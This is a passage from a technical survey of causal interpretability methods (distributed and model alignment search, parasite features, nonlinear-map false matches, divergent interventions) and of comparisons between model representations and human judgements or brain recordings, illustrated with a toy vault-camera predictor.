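Satchel Grant designed *Model Alignment Search* to avoid the weaknesses of stitching. It applies distributed alignment search to two networks at once. Each network has its own matrix, Q₁ or Q₂, which rotates or reflects its hidden states and scales them all by the same factor. The researcher runs network 1 on the base and network 2 on the source, and then replaces the state of network 1 with

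Q₁⁻¹[(I − S₁)Q₁**h**₁ + S₂Q₂**h**₂],

where S₁ and S₂ select the shared coordinates. If the networks differ in size, zeros or deletions make the vectors fit. Unlike a stitch, this swap leaves the rest of network 1's state in place.

Training covers four kinds of swap, from each network to the other and from each network to itself. In the simplest version, the correct answer after a swap is the source network's answer. The swaps within a network help exclude the null space. If the shared coordinate in A were *c*, swapping it within A would never change A's output, so those swaps would often fail. The reported score is the IIA of the worst direction. The method also needs fewer matrices to compare many networks than stitching in every direction does. For ten networks, it needs 10 instead of 90.

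When applied to A and B, this version matches A's *d* with B's *c*, and all four kinds of swap succeed. The match is correct in that each coordinate determines its network's answer, but it does not reflect that the diamond sets *d* while the camera sets *c*. A researcher who wants to know about the diamond has to choose labels that depend on it. With those labels, swaps within B fail and the worst score drops.

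### Counting networks

The main experiments in *Model Alignment Search* use small networks that count. Each network receives between 1 and 20 symbols of three kinds, followed by a signal, and must then produce the same number of response symbols and stop. Some of the networks are *recurrent*, meaning that they process one symbol at a time and carry forward a single hidden state. Others are two-layer transformers, which have access to all the earlier symbols. All of them reached an accuracy above 99.99 per cent.

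The similarity scores disagreed with the swap results in two cases. Swaps between recurrent networks that differed only in their random start worked almost perfectly, both for hidden states and for *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the input symbols. But RSA scored the embeddings much lower than the hidden states. When Grant compared recurrent networks with transformers, the hidden states scored fairly high on RSA and CKA, but the swaps mostly failed.

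The second disagreement likely arises because the two kinds of network use the count differently. A recurrent network has to keep the count in its hidden state, because it carries nothing else from one step to the next. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) uses distributed alignment search to test for number variables in such networks. The transformers in this line of work recompute the count from the earlier symbols at every step, so changing the count in a transformer's hidden state at one step does not affect the count at the next.

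The two kinds of network can therefore have similar states at each step, since both states reflect the count, but only the recurrent network's state affects later steps. This doesn't show that the transformer lacks a concept of number, since it represents the count and behaves accordingly, but doesn't store the count where the test intervenes. A variant of the method swaps the states at every position up to a chosen step, which can work for networks that recompute the count.

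The first disagreement is weaker evidence about RSA in general than it may appear, because the low score for embeddings came from using Spearman's rank correlation. With ordinary correlation, the score rose almost to its maximum. An embedding depends only on the symbol, and the task has only a few symbols, so there are few distinct distances to rank. Small differences between nearly equal distances could easily change the ranking.

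Grant also compared how many dimensions each method needs. With distributed alignment search or Model Alignment Search, four coordinates were enough to transfer the behaviour of the recurrent counting networks. Stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2. We would expect this if the stitching layer draws on the null space and produces only what the receiving network needs.

Other experiments compared the number variable across recurrent networks trained on different tasks. Some networks had to respond with the count modulo 4, and others with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Distributed alignment search found a single number variable in each kind of network, but the variables did not transfer well between the two kinds, so the networks seem to encode number differently. Their codes may still have something in common, because the method allowed only rotations, reflections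 and uniform scaling. Two codes for the same numbers that differ by an uneven stretch would also transfer badly.

A comparison with networks that do arithmetic is more informative. These networks read a series of additions and subtractions, and must track both the running total and the number of operations left. The count in a counting network transferred well to the number of operations left, and less well to the running total. Restricting the running total to the same range, 1 to 10, reduced the gap but did not close it. If causal role is the criterion, then "three operations to go" and "a total of three" may involve different concepts of three within the same network, and the first is closer to counting.

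These results come from simple tasks, with two random starts for each kind of network and two more for some comparisons. Grant presents them as a proof of principle and notes that the method doesn't guarantee that swaps exclude all irrelevant activity. He also tried the method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning some copies on toxic text and others on nontoxic text. Swaps worked better between two toxic copies than between a toxic copy and a nontoxic one, but the corresponding difference for nontoxic copies wasn't significant.

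### Transfer between language models

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested whether similar representations make causal transfer possible between language models from different companies. He first trained a small network to convert hidden states from a middle layer of one model into those of another. He then converted the first model's state for one of 20 questions and checked whether the closest of the second model's 20 states was the one for the same question. It was 45 to 50 per cent of the time for three pairs of models that generate text from left to right, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

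He then inserted converted states into the second model while it processed a neutral prompt and let it write freely. A trial succeeded if the text was closest to the source question in the second model's own representation. In the control condition, he inserted the state for a different question. He ran 30 trials for each pair of models.

| Models | Correct state found after conversion | Success after insertion | Success in the control |
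|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The pair with the highest conversion score had no causal effect. Even where insertion worked, the text usually did not answer the source question. A state from a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and a state from a question about the wheels of a bicycle led to text about animals' legs. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that insertion transferred an activation pattern with a causal effect, but does not claim that it transferred the pattern's meaning.

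The evidence is thin. The only positive result was 7 successes in 30 trials, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.047, and AI agents wrote the code and did the statistical analysis. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the insertion replaces the whole state at one position, as a stitch does, and may have used the wrong layer for Mistral-7B. The results do show, on a small scale, that finding the right state by its position doesn't guarantee that the receiving model will use it.

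In the same experiments, CKA failed when comparing Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture. In the middle layers, the CKA score was about 0.01 for the trained models and about 0.8 for untrained copies with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activations in the trained models that dominate the score. A measure based on which states are nearest neighbours rated the trained models as more similar than the untrained copies, as expected.

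### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Distributed alignment search needs a causal model to test, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks carry out the same algorithm when we can't say what the algorithm is. Their method uses both causal role and similarity geometry. They first identify the components that don't affect a network's behaviour on the task, and alter them to produce variants that should all share the network's algorithm. They then compare hidden states by measuring how well a linear map converts one network's states into another's.

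If two networks carry out the same algorithm, variants of one should be no closer to each other than to variants of the other. The *congruity* score is 1 when variants of the same network are closer in half of the comparisons and 0 when they are closer in all of them.

The vault shows why this could work. A and B match perfectly when compared directly. But suppose the unit for *c* has random values in the variants of A, and the unit for *d* does in the variants of B. Two variants of A then share *d*, while a variant of A and a variant of B share nothing. Scrambling the null space leaves only the activity that affects behaviour, and comparing the geometry of that activity reveals the difference between A and B.

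Sun and Toneva first checked the method on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and these had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another. The other two used counting, and their average congruity with the sorting algorithms was 0.01.

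Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier studies had found that models within each family use the same mechanism for this task, but that the two families use different mechanisms. The average congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain why.

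Sun and Toneva used the earlier studies to decide which components to alter, so their agreement with those studies is not independent confirmation. Researchers can use their method without describing the algorithm, but they still need interventions to find out which parts of each network matter. If they scramble a component they wrongly consider irrelevant, the variants no longer share the original algorithm, and comparing hidden states can't reveal the mistake.

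## How causal tests can report false matches

Distributed alignment search trains an *alignment map*, an invertible function that transforms activations so that each hypothesised variable has its own coordinates. If the map is flexible enough, it can make the swaps succeed by performing computation that the network doesn't perform.

### A false story about network B

Network B outputs what the camera shows, *c*, and ignores the diamond, *d*. Suppose someone proposes that B first computes whether the diamond is in place (D) and whether the camera is accurate (F), then outputs D if the camera is accurate and the opposite of D if it isn't. This causal model gives B's output in all four situations, because an inaccurate camera shows the opposite of the truth.

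Under the model, B's output should flip whenever we swap in a different value of D. Swapping the first coordinate never changes B's output, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0.5. No linear map can bring it to 1, because changing D from 0 to 1 has to raise the output when the camera shows no diamond and lower it when the camera shows one, but a linear map produces the same displacement in both cases.

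A nonlinear map can do it. It exchanges the states (0, 1) and (0, 0) and leaves the other two alone.

| B's hidden state (*d*, *c*) | Coordinates after the map (D, F) | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

In one pair, the base is the theft with fake footage, (0, 1), and the source is the ordinary situation, (1, 1). The map turns the base into (0, 0), the swap turns that into (1, 0), and undoing the map gives (1, 0), for which B outputs 0. The model also predicts 0, since the diamond is now in place and the camera is inaccurate. B's output matches the model's prediction for all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 1.

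The map, not B, computes whether *d* and *c* agree. When we undo the map after a swap, it writes the result into the coordinate that B reads. An owner who trusted the score would mistakenly conclude that B tracks the diamond and misreports it when the footage is fake.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is possible for almost any network and any algorithm. If the alignment map can be any invertible function at each layer, then every swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts, given five assumptions:

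- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

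The proof relies on a single coordinate being able to take uncountably many values. The inputs are countable, so the states they produce are too, and a map can give every state its own value in *every* coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of any variable that the algorithm computes from the input.

A swap combines coordinates from different inputs into a point that no input produces. The map is still unconstrained at such points, so we can assign each one an unused hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such states exist, and there are always enough of them to keep the map invertible. Repeating this layer by layer completes the proof.

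The resulting map is in effect a lookup table. To build it, we need to know in advance what answer each combination should give and which hidden states produce it.

The second and third assumptions are the most likely to fail. A ReLU layer can send different inputs to the same state, although Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding, and they found no collisions in the small networks they tested. Some language models also have tokens that no hidden state makes the most probable.

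### Maps that do the task themselves

The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with an invertible neural network as the map. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality relations was again lower in deeper layers. With the nonlinear map, it was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network combines the two relations. In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

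They also used the task in which the model must name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. The causal model had one variable, the order in which the names recur. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100 per cent. The search also aligned the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though they scored lower than their random versions. One suggested reason is that late in training the states of such small models cluster around a few directions, which leaves less variation for the map to use.

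The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the random models. If the swaps succeed in a network that can't do the task, the map must be supplying the missing computation.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. In one experiment, they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and the IIA was low. So the map had learned something about particular names rather than how the model tracks names in general. But the maps in the main experiments succeeded on sentences outside their training data. Held-out sentences can therefore expose memorisation only if they differ from the training sentences in whatever the map could have memorised, such as the names.

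Geiger, Harding and Icard give a more philosophical reply, in which the choice of admissible maps depends on the purpose of a computational explanation. If we want an explanation to help us predict how a system will generalise, a map that needs the answers in advance is useless, however well it fits. This seems a good reason to reject lookup tables, but it gives less guidance on moderately complex maps that generalise to some new inputs and not others.

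If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes in another way, but once we allow nonlinear maps, we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. This is called the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who use probes have long faced the same problem, since a complex probe can learn a property that the network doesn't make available. They have responded by measuring how much a probe can memorise, or by reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, but they haven't settled on a rule.

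During training, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to do the naming task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A linear map approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly with the model's accuracy. This gives some reason to think the linear map was detecting what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't formalize it, and even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

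### Linear maps that read one thing and write another

An invertible linear map can also produce a false match. If the researcher swaps one coordinate, the new state is

**h**(new) = **h**(base) + [**r** · (**h**(source) − **h**(base))] **w**.

The vector **r** determines what the swap reads from the two states, and **w** determines what it writes into the base. The map has to satisfy **r** · **w** = 1, but **r** and **w** can point in different directions. They have to be the same only if the map is a rotation or reflection.

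In network B, let **r** be (1, 0) and **w** be (1, 1). The swap reads only the diamond but adds the difference to both coordinates. If the owner tests only on days when the camera is accurate, all four pairs succeed, and the diamond appears to control B's output. If the owner tests all four situations and counts any output above ½ as 1, 12 of the 16 pairs succeed, compared with 8 when the swap changes only the first coordinate.

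Makelov and colleagues described a related *subspace illusion* in 2024, which needs only a rotation. It combines a direction that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the inputs. If the owner of the vault runs every test with the camera showing a diamond, then in B *d* varies without affecting the output, and *c* is dormant. Swapping the component along the diagonal between them from a source without the diamond into a base with it changes (*d*, *c*) from (1, 1) to (½, ½). B's output falls from 1 to ½, which looks like an effect of the missing diamond.

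Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because the intervention uses the network's null space. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation can lie partly in the null space of later layers. For example, a network's state might move by (1, 1) whenever the diamond returns, while the next layer reads only the first coordinate. Swapping along (1, 1) then changes the second coordinate, which the next layer ignores, but it moves the state along the same direction that the network itself uses for the diamond. The reply shows that use of the null space can't be what makes a match false, but not that the match in B is sound.

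*Parasite Features* instead proposes that a match is false if the map joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the network, one that separates inputs by some feature and one that steers the output. A *parasite feature* is a variable that appears only because the map uses the first direction to push states along the second. Neither direction has to lie in a null space. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the states cluster tightly enough along the first, relative to their distance from the point on the second where the output changes. A rotation needs wider gaps between the clusters because it can't amplify the push.

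Their first experiment looked for a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". They used Pythia-1B and a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could also stretch and shear two of the coordinates. Swapping the subject's gender then strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had weaker effects. The flexible map also did better than rotations in Qwen2-1.5B, but the two did about equally well in GPT-2 Medium.

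Nobody would believe that rule, so this match is harmless. The second experiment is more worrying because its variable is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that language models do too. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99 per cent of such sums correctly, but searches using rotations had not found a carry variable in it. The more flexible map seemed to find one, since replacing "carry" with "no carry" lowered the model's answer by 10, as predicted.

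Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number. No sensible way of adding has a carry that changes the sum by 3, so a method that readily finds such a carry provides little evidence that the model has the ordinary carry.

Sutter and colleagues erased the two directions they had found with the map, and the model still answered 98.8 per cent of sums correctly, compared with 99.1 per cent before. When they erased two random directions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent. The map's directions were therefore almost unnecessary for addition, though models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

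The researchers also moved the model's states to points all over the plane of the two directions and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry lay on opposite sides of one diagonal, but the model's answer changed across the other diagonal. In a comparison case, subject-verb agreement in number, the original sentences already lay in the regions that produced their own verbs, and the direction that separated the sentences also steered the answer.

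Testing on new inputs is less effective here than against lookup tables. In another experiment, the map made the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that the map had never seen, the swaps multiplied the probability of the target sentiment relative to the other by 37 on average. The false link works on new words because the model has directions for both topic and sentiment, and both apply to new words.

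Whether a feature counts as a parasite depends on when two directions are causally unrelated, which Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. They count two directions as unrelated if the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, or if moving along one direction doesn't affect where the other changes the output. Either condition is sufficient. Cases are harder to judge when the features are related but the model processes them separately. A parasite match also doesn't show that the model lacks the variable. The model could represent the carry, for example, in a form that no linear map can isolate.

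### States that the network never produces

Some of these swaps create unusual states. For example, the parasite swap in B produces (1, 2) when the base is the theft with fake footage and the source is an intact diamond, although neither coordinate exceeds 1 in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such states are and when they matter.

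Swapping coordinates between a network's natural states tends to create states outside the natural region. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies √2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that enough coordinate swaps will leave a region of natural states unless the region is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates. It also reports measurable divergence from natural states for three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search.

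Such divergence does not undermine a claim about behaviour if it stays in the behavioural null space. In network A, for example, setting *c* to 1,000 would not change the output. The same change may still undermine a claim about a later layer or about individual units.

Divergence is harmful when it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. An unnatural state might produce the predicted answer through such a pathway and seem to confirm the hypothesis. It might also cause a change that the test doesn't record. Suppose B has an alarm that sounds whenever the second coordinate exceeds 1.5, which never happens in ordinary situations. The swap puts B in the state (1, 2), which gives the predicted answer but also sets off the alarm. An owner who checks only the answer won't notice that B is in an abnormal condition.

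Satchel Grant and colleagues propose a remedy that penalizes the search when swapped states are far from the natural distribution. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced divergence while the swaps succeeded as often as before. A version that applies the penalty only to the directions being swapped also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks. They present this as a first step because it reduces all divergence, not just the harmful kind.

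It also wouldn't have exposed the false account of B, because every swap in that example ends at one of the four corners, all of which B produces naturally. A parasite feature can likewise move a state to a place that the network often reaches from other inputs, but not from that one.

### Several causal models for one network

Both accounts of B pass the test. "B outputs what the camera shows" has an IIA of 1 without any map, and "B misreports the diamond" also has an IIA of 1 with the nonlinear map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of its results, one algorithm can also align with several different parts of the same network.

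Having more than one causal model isn't always a defect. "The bird pecks at red things" and a longer account of how its eye detects red can both be true, because one merges details that the other keeps. But the two accounts of B conflict, because the diamond influences the answer in the first and not in the second. We can decide between them by erasing *d* from B's hidden state, which doesn't change B's answers. We could also allow only linear maps, which would rule out the second account.

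A concept often occupies a group of coordinates, or *block*, and different networks may arrange the values within a block differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that the changes of coordinates that preserve every causal model with one concept per block are exactly those that transform each block by an invertible function, which can be nonlinear, and then reorder the coordinates. This result requires the researcher to keep track of where each block has gone.

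Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one such causal model. Their example is an XOR of two coordinates, which is nearly the map in the story about B. In the original coordinates, setting *c* to 1 makes the camera show a diamond. In the new coordinates (D, F), the same intervention copies the current value of D into F instead of setting a variable to a constant, and neither D nor F alone encodes what the camera shows.

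The result implies that researchers who intervene on a group of features, such as several sparse autoencoder features that together represent one concept, should swap the whole group. Its individual members may have no stable meaning from one trained network to the next. Zaghw and colleagues also report a small experiment with independently trained autoencoders, in which interventions on whole blocks kept roughly their intended effects when transferred from one autoencoder to another. But the theorem assumes that the blocks already have the right causal meaning, so although it identifies which changes preserve a sound match, it can't be used to check whether a match is sound.

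### Linearity as an assumption about geometry

A successful swap is therefore evidence about a network only if researchers restrict the maps in advance, based on an assumption about how the network might encode its variables. They usually require the maps to be linear, which is an assumption about the geometry of the hidden states.

A linear swap can turn each natural state into the natural state with a different value of *d* only if the states for the four situations form a parallelogram. The displacement depends only on the source and base values of *d*, so returning the diamond must move the state by the same amount in the same direction whether or not the camera shows the diamond. If the search is restricted to rotations, the parallelogram must also be a rectangle.

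A causal test that allows any invertible linear map still depends on geometry, but less than similarity scores do. A linear change that preserves function can turn a square into a rectangle or a slanted parallelogram, which alters RSA scores, but it keeps parallel sides parallel. The causal test is therefore unaffected by the changes that make similarity scores unreliable.

Trained networks probably have that geometry for some variables but not others. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. A circle doesn't rule out linear maps, because we can replace both coordinates of its plane together. They also cite recurrent networks that store sequences in a way that linear methods can't separate. If a variable is stored that way, a low IIA with linear maps would be weak evidence about whether the network uses it.

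### Controls for a causal test

The known failures suggest a set of checks, and each has blind spots.

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the class of maps in advance, and report scores for simpler classes too | A match that appears only with a powerful map | Parasite features within the chosen class |
| Repeat the search on a network with random weights or one that fails the task | A map that does the task itself | False links between directions that the network learned in training |
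| Test on inputs with new content, such as unseen names | Memorised answers | Parasite features, which can carry over to new words |
| Search for absurd variables, such as a carry that adds 3 | A map that can link almost any feature to any output | A false match that happens to work only for the plausible variable |
| Erase the swapped directions, and compare with erasing random ones | A variable that the network doesn't need | Variables for which the network has a backup |
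| Record the outputs across the whole plane of swapped directions | Separate directions for reading and steering | Structure in variables with many dimensions |
| Measure how far swapped states lie from natural ones | Swaps that may rely on unused pathways | False matches whose states all look natural |
| Test rival causal models with the same class of maps | A score that doesn't favour the hypothesis | Rivals that nobody has proposed |

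The absurd-variable control is especially useful because it tests the same map, on the same network, against a claim we already know is false. If the vault's owner finds a direction in the predictor that seems to represent "the diamond is in the vault", they could check whether the same method also makes the colour of the vault's door control the answer. If it does, the owner can learn little from the first result about what the predictor's answer depends on.

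## Comparing a model with people, whose internal states cannot be swapped

The vault's owner could run all of these controls on the predictor but none on a person, because nobody can copy a chosen part of someone's brain state while they look at one picture and insert it while they look at another. When one system is a person, researchers have therefore relied mostly on similarity geometry. In their 2023 review, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe how cognitive scientists treat people as black boxes and infer their representations from behaviour, for example by asking how similar things seem and mapping similar things close together. Neuroscientists can instead compute a similarity matrix from brain recordings, and RSA can use a matrix from either source.

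Researchers can intervene on what a person sees. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) describes studies that use a network to design images that strongly activate a chosen neuron or brain area. RSA involves no such causal interaction. *MAME* uses feedback from human viewers to search for *metamers*, different images that look the same. Its results suggest that models and people process low-level features differently even though they agree well about higher-level ones. But a new image changes many internal variables at once, so these tests can't isolate a single variable as a swap can.

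### From odd-one-out choices to a similarity matrix

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least. If the objects are a sheep, a tapir and a cake, someone who picks the cake treats the sheep and the tapir as the most similar pair. Hebart and colleagues collected 4.7 million of these choices from 12,340 people, as Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*. The choices covered 1,854 objects, which can form about a billion triplets. People therefore judged less than half of one per cent of the possible triplets, and researchers need a model to predict the rest.

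The usual kind of model gives each object *i* a vector **x***ᵢ* and takes the similarity of two objects to be the dot product S*ᵢⱼ* = **x***ᵢ*·**x***ⱼ*. The probability that a person picks *k* as the odd one out is then

exp(S*ᵢⱼ*) / (exp(S*ᵢⱼ*) + exp(S*ᵢₖ*) + exp(S*ⱼₖ*)).

If the similarity is 2 for the sheep and the tapir and 0 for the other two pairs, people should pick the cake as the odd one out 79 per cent of the time. The researcher adjusts the vectors until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices. The dot products of the fitted vectors form the human similarity matrix.

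Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change any of these probabilities, so the choices don't determine the axes. For Hebart's data, the fitting method settles the axes by also requiring the dimensions to be sparse, because sparse dimensions are easier for people to interpret.

The choices also depend on what people have in mind. Suppose the vault's owner compares the ordinary situation, the theft with fake footage, and the theft that the camera shows. An owner thinking about security will pick the first, the only one with the diamond in place, but the same owner thinking about footage will pick the third, the only one in which the camera shows no diamond.

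Studdiford and colleagues gave a similar task to 77 language models. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 of the objects and built its similarity map from the answers. They didn't use the models' activations, because nobody has a general way to decide which layers of different models to compare with people. Models trained to follow instructions were among the most human-like, while the number of parameters mattered little. But the study compared only the behaviour of models and people, so a model could give human-like answers about similarity without having the same geometry in any of its layers.

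### Training a model toward the human matrix

In an earlier study described in the 2023 review, Muttenthaler's group found that most vision models agreed poorly with people's similarity judgements. They could reduce the gap by learning a linear transformation of the models' representations. The original representation could still be recovered wherever the transformation was invertible, so much of what people's judgements reflect was probably already in the models, but with the wrong weight.

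Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used this idea to retrain whole networks. *Nature* published the final version in 2025. Human data exist for too few images to retrain a large network directly, so the method, called AligNet, has three steps:

1. The researchers freeze a large vision model and fit a linear map, plus a constant, from its representations to people's odd-one-out choices. They penalise maps that distort the original geometry more than necessary. The result is a *teacher*.
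2. They sort a large collection of photographs into clusters by the teacher's representations. They then form triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gives the probability of each choice.
3. They train other networks, the *students*, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher matched people's choices on 61.7 per cent of test triplets, compared with an estimated ceiling of 66.7 per cent given how much people disagree. To test the students independently, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet.

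| Kind of triplet | Students before | Students after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three items within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Guessing would score 33 per cent, so the worst student began barely above chance on broad categories. The students could score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because the test compares each answer with the majority's, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

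Retraining rearranged categories sensibly. One student had represented lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures and colours, but after retraining it represented them close to other animals. Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset when the students learned each category from a single labelled image. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

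More alignment doesn't always help. According to the 2023 review, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning from few examples, in which models that agreed closely with people and models that disagreed strongly both needed much less data than models in between. AligNet's gains are compatible with this, but they don't imply that moving a model's similarity matrix closer to the human one always improves the model.

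It is less clear that the reorganised features drive the students' own decisions. In the classification tests, the researchers trained new linear readouts on the students' representations. Retraining the students is an intervention on their weights, and the gains are good evidence that it made categories easier to read from few examples. But the researchers did not intervene on the reorganised features in any of the main experiments. They could, for instance, swap the component that separates animals from plants between the representations of a lizard and a fruit, and check whether the classification changes.

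The training objective doesn't require this, because it depends only on the student's similarity matrix, which doesn't include the output weights. If the vault's owner is the teacher and represents the four situations as a square, network B already gives the right probabilities for every triplet. The loss is at its minimum, so training changes nothing, and B continues to output what the camera shows.

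### Writing the human concept as a causal model

Researchers can write a causal model of how the concept is supposed to work and use it in place of a person. They then test the network against this model with distributed alignment search.

This approach needs no brain recordings, and it is the only substitute that tests a named concept directly. But it assumes that the causal model describes the person correctly, which is hard to check because different causal models can predict the same behaviour, as the three models of the equality task did. Swaps could distinguish between them in a network, but we can't swap internal states in the people whose reasoning the task was designed to study.

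We can change people's beliefs by telling them things, but this method is imprecise. If someone tells the owner that the diamond is gone while the camera still shows it, the owner will probably also start to doubt the camera, so the experiment will have changed two variables. Many concepts are also hard to describe briefly. For example, a yes-or-no variable for "is a bird" leaves out people's graded inferences about robins and penguins.

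These problems may be smaller for the vault than for psychology. The owner can stipulate what "in the vault" means, and the test can succeed whether or not the owner's brain computes it the same way the network does. A successful test would show that the network's concept matches the stipulated one, but would leave open whether the network shares the owner's concept in any richer sense.

### Feeding brain recordings into a network

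Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a stricter test of whether a brain region corresponds to a layer of a network. If it does, the network should still recognise the object when we replace the layer's activity with activity from the brain region. For example, when a monkey looks at a car, the network should output "car" without receiving any image.

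They used VGG-16, an image classifier, with two sets of human brain scans and one set of recordings from macaques. For each brain region and layer, they fitted a linear map from brain activity to the layer's activations, using seven eighths of the images. They then converted the brain activity for the remaining images into activations, inserted these at that layer, and ran the rest of the network. For the human data, they checked whether the network gave the right category. The images shown to the macaques didn't fit the network's categories, so for those they compared its output with its output for the image itself.

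Earlier studies had matched early visual areas to early model layers and later areas to later layers. Sexton and Love reproduced that pattern in the macaque data with a standard regression method. In their own test, however, every region, even the primary visual cortex, where cortical processing of vision begins, worked best when connected to a late layer. They suggest that later areas send information about the object's category back to earlier ones. A small part of the activity in an early area could then carry the category, while most of it reflected simple visual features and dominated the regression. In the macaque recordings, activity in the earlier area helped predict later activity in the higher area before prediction in the other direction appeared. For category information, prediction from the higher area to the earlier one came first, as they had expected.

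One objection is that brain recordings may be too poor to drive early layers, which have many units. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to support it. They also show that the method isn't inherently biased toward late layers, since compressed pixel data worked best in the earliest ones, and that the network tends to remove added noise as processing continues. These are good reasons to think the late-layer matches aren't an artefact, but weaker reasons to think early areas and early layers don't correspond, since poor scan quality could still explain a failed insertion.

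The more serious limitation is that this method is model stitching with a brain in place of the first network, so, like the stitch from A to B, it can succeed by relying on information that the first system carries but never uses. For example, the category information in the primary visual cortex might not affect what the person recognises. In the macaque study, the animals only looked at the images, so the data include no decisions that this information could have influenced.

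The results still provide some evidence about content. O'Connell, Chun and Kreiman also mapped macaque recordings onto a network, and could identify categories whose brain data they had left out when fitting the map. That is hard to explain unless the brain and the network arrange some categories in similar ways.

### Using recordings as targets for swaps

With recordings, a researcher can swap a person's states into the network, but a swap from the network into the person has no output to observe. *Model Alignment Search* uses a recorded state in place of that output. The researcher works out which values the person's state should encode after an imagined swap, then searches the recordings for a real state that encodes them, called a *counterfactual latent*. The researcher trains the alignment maps so that the state constructed by the swap resembles the counterfactual latent in both position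 and direction. This *counterfactual-latent objective* is added to the ordinary training on swaps into the network.

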